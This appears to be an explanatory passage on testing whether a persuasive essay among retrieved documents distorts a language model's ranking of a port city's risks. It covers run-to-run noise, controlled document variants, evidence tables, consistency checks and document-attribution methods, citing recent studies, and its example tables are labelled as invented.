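Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, doesn't remove the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' scores on programming tasks still varied between identical runs at that setting. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

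Conclusions can also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided three times, from the same simulated data, whether financial returns were predictable. When the data contained no real pattern, all three decisions matched in 85% of cases for the model Sol, 80% for Opus, 70% for Terra and 45% for Qwen3-32B. When the data contained a weak real pattern, Qwen3-32B's decisions matched in only 15% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

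The noise floor also depends on the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models repeatedly score the importance of various predictors for 20 questions. Agreement among the resulting rankings averaged between 0.25 and 0.5, where 1 is full agreement. Llama-3.3-70B reproduced its ranking almost perfectly for some questions but varied widely on others, so the officials need to measure the noise on their own question.

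A fixed threshold for tau would be a poor substitute, because the effect of one swap depends on how many items are ranked. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Portuguese, follows a convention that treats rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. It ranked 15 search systems, which make 105 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau only to 0.98. With five risks, the same swap lowers it to 0.8, and a value of 0.9 is impossible.

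Suppose the officials run the model 20 times with the essay and 20 times without it. They calculate tau for every pair of runs within each group and for every pair between the groups. If tau averages 0.8 within the groups and 0.4 between them, the essay probably changed the ranking. To check, they can randomly split the 40 rankings into two groups of 20 several thousand times and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the real ones do.

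With only a few runs, a difference in rankings can easily be due to chance. Suppose D comes first in all three runs with the essay and in none of three runs without it. Even if the essay had no effect, all three first places would fall in the runs with the essay one time in 20. With five runs of each, the same all-or-none split would occur one time in 252.

### Changing one thing at a time

| Change to the documents | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
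|---|---|---|
| Remove the essay | Full essay | The essay's total effect |
| Replace it with a neutral article of equal length | Full essay | The essay's argument and style, apart from the effect of adding any text about the barrier |
| Reduce it to its bare claims | Full essay | Presentation |
| Delete the verdict from the bare claims | Bare claims | The assertion that D is the greatest danger |
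| Reorder the documents | Original order | Position |
| Paraphrase the essay | Full essay | Exact wording |
| Add the paraphrase beside the original | Full essay | Repetition |

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested three of these changes on questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia articles. They removed a passage the model had used, replaced it with one on the same topic that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

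| Model | Unchanged | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 48 | 49 | 67 |

Replacing the passage did about as much harm as removing it, so the models depended on its content, not just on having some text on the topic. Adding a duplicate barely changed accuracy but sometimes changed the model's confidence. In one case, Qwen kept its correct answer while its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Recording only the ranking could miss a similar effect, so the officials should also record any probability the model gives for D.

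*RARE* (2025), a robustness test for retrieval systems, used earlier versions of both the paraphrase and the deleted verdict. It paraphrases a document by translating it into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. To remove the answer while keeping the style, it deletes the words that state the answer. A person should check that a paraphrase makes the same claims as the original, with the same confidence.

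Reordering is necessary because position can have a large effect. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models tasks with many items to process at once, arranged in particular patterns. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst patterns. Random shuffles would probably have smaller effects than patterns designed to reveal the problem. Ma used three articles of matched length, few enough to try every order. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the officials might put the essay first, in the middle and last, and shuffle the others.

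The version with only the bare claims also needs to match the original essay's length, because cutting an essay to three sentences removes most of its text along with its drama. Adding a plain description of the barrier can restore the length. The three claims might be that the barrier has one control room, that the room depends on one unprotected network, and, as the essay's verdict, that an attack is the city's greatest danger.

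Here are invented results for five versions, with 20 runs of each:

| Version | Most common ranking | Tau with the top row | Runs with D first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No essay | A B C D E | 1.0 | 0 |
| Neutral article | A B C D E | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bare claims without the verdict | A B D C E | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bare claims with the verdict | A D B C E | 0.6 | 5 |
| Full essay | D A B C E | 0.4 | 17 |

The essay's facts about the network move D from fourth place to third. Its verdict moves D to second without adding any evidence, and its dramatic presentation moves D to first. Any shift that remains when the essay is reduced to its bare claims comes from its content and may be justified, unless the verdict alone produced it. If the shift disappears, the presentation caused it, and the officials have no reason to change their priorities.

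The move from fourth to third is a single swap, no larger than the difference between two runs with identical inputs, so the officials can detect it only by looking at all the runs. If D came third in 15 of 20 runs with the facts and in 3 of 20 without the essay, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### An evidence table for the ranking

These comparisons show what moved the ranking, but not which version of it is right. For that, the officials can ask the model to give a probability and a loss for each risk, the source of each figure and the type of evidence. The model must be free to answer "no estimate", or it may invent a number to fill the cell. A completed table might look like this, again with invented figures:

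| Risk | Chance in a year | Evidence for the chance | Loss | Evidence for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flood | 2% | Count: one in 50 years of city records | $50m | Recorded cost: city records |
| B. Cyberattack | 10% | Count: one in 10 years of insurers' files | $5m | Recorded cost: insurers' files |
| C. Warehouse fire | 4% | Count: two in 50 years of fire service records | $5m | Recorded cost: insurers' files |
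| D. Barrier disabled | 0.01% | Reasoned speculation: an analyst's three guesses, multiplied | $500m | Expert estimate: engineer's report |
| E. Crane collapse | No estimate | None found | $2m | Expert estimate: repair quotation |

If the model cited the essay for D's probability, an official could open it and see that the number isn't there.

A risk can still be ranked without an estimate, as long as the ranking shows that the estimate is missing. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* names three security risks for which the incident records provided no usable estimate, and places them by expert vote alone. When it ranks risks by incident data, it gives each one a range of plausible positions, some spanning ten or more places.

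The officials can work out a similar range for the crane (E). With a loss of $2m, a collapse would need a yearly chance above 2.5% to rank above D, 10% to rank above C and 50% to rank above the flood. They can therefore rule out ranking the crane first, unless they think it is more likely than not to collapse in any given year.

### Does the ranking follow from the table?

Multiplying each chance by its loss gives $1m for A, $0.5m for B, $0.2m for C and $0.05m for D, which ranks them A, B, C, D. With the essay in its input, the model ranked them D, A, B, C. The two rankings disagree on three of the six pairs, giving a tau of 0, so the model's ranking doesn't follow from the table under the rule the officials set. If the officials had asked for extra weight on ruinous losses, they would need to apply that rule to the table instead.

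They should request the table and the ranking in separate conversations, because a model asked for both at once can make the figures fit the ranking, for example by raising D's chance to 0.3%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which tested whether models' medical decisions matched their stated probabilities. Four model configurations, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, gave the probability that a patient had a condition and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

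In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities lacked. The difference was usually small for the stronger models. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A mismatch between ranking and table may therefore only mean that the model used relevant evidence it left out of the table. The officials can ask what is missing and check whether the documents contain it.

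The instruction that links probabilities to decisions should also have the same wording in every run. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models acted at different probability thresholds when given supposedly equivalent wordings of this instruction.

The table's figures may also contradict one another. When Murray and colleagues had a language model estimate how much AI would help attackers, it sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task than for an easier one, although they expected the opposite. They add that the model's estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty better than their own ordering.

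Loss estimates need similar checks, especially when they include things without a market price, such as disruption or distress. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements of what things are worth to a person were consistent. For example, a model that values one item at $30 and another at $20 should also judge $10 to be a fair payment for swapping them. The researchers found that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The officials could similarly ask the model how many times worse the barrier disaster would be than the flood, and compare its answer with the factor of ten implied by the table.

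### Deciding whether the essay has a point

The test can't show whether the network is unprotected or how much that should count. An engineer can check the network, and the table helps in judging how much weight to give the answer. One of the three guesses behind the analyst's 0.01% was a 5% chance that an intruder gains control of the barrier.

If the unprotected network raises the chance of gaining control from 5% to 20%, D's probability becomes 0.04% and its expected loss becomes $0.2m, the same as the warehouse fire's. Ranking D third would then be defensible. But even if an intruder were certain to gain control, D's probability would be only 0.2% and its expected loss $1m, the same as the flood's. The fact in the essay can't put D alone in first place unless the other estimates are wrong too.

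This calculation is only as good as its inputs, so someone still has to examine where the important figures came from.

### Rankings that never move

A model could pass every comparison by ignoring the documents. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a method that always gives the same ranking, such as alphabetical order, looks perfectly stable. Alphabetical order is also the correct ranking in the port city example.

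Running the model without documents shows what it would have answered anyway. Jain and Vedam ran this control and found that Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell from 58% to 22% without documents, so the documents mattered. The officials can also add a test record that ought to change the ranking, such as an insurer's report that a cyberattack would cost $50m instead of $5m. The expected loss from cyberattacks would rise to $5m, and B should move to first place. If it doesn't, the fact that the essay left the ranking unchanged isn't evidence of good judgement.

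A stable ranking can also hide contradictory judgements. A model might rate the flood above the cyberattack, the cyberattack above the fire and the fire above the flood, so that any ranking must contradict one of those judgements. Pokharel and colleagues looked for such loops in three small models' pairwise comparisons of people in need of housing or emergency care. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings on all four datasets but the least consistent judgements on three of them. With five risks, an official can check for loops with ten comparisons. Neither ranking stability nor a check for loops would detect a model that consistently favours dramatic dangers.

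### Cost and overlapping documents

The full essay and the seven changes make eight versions, so 20 runs of each take 160 runs. If the officials don't know which document to suspect, removing each of the ten in turn takes 220 runs, including the runs with nothing removed. With access to the model's probabilities, they could avoid most of the repetition. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines a document's leave-one-out score as

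score = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except this one)

If removing the essay cuts the probability of the original ranking from 40% to 4%, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. Scoring every document this way takes one pass through the model for each document and one more for the full set. Many commercial systems don't provide the probabilities, though. For large collections, *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of passes by removing random combinations of sources. With 32 combinations, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out and several other methods.

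Removing one document at a time can miss the influence of documents that support the same answer. In 7 of 51 questions that Jain and Vedam examined, removing either supporting passage left the model's answer unchanged, but removing both changed it. If two essays argue against the barrier, deleting either one might not change the ranking, and the officials would wrongly conclude that neither had affected it. They should remove similar documents together, or add one essay to a set that contains neither. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* takes a related approach, comparing how much a model's answers vary when it has one document alone and when it has all of them.

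Even many runs test only one essay, one question and one model. Testing whether a model generally favours dramatic commentary would require many essays and many sets of risks, with different correct orders. Because the documents are fixed, the test also misses any effect the essay had on the original search, where it may have led the agent to look for more about the barrier and less about floods.
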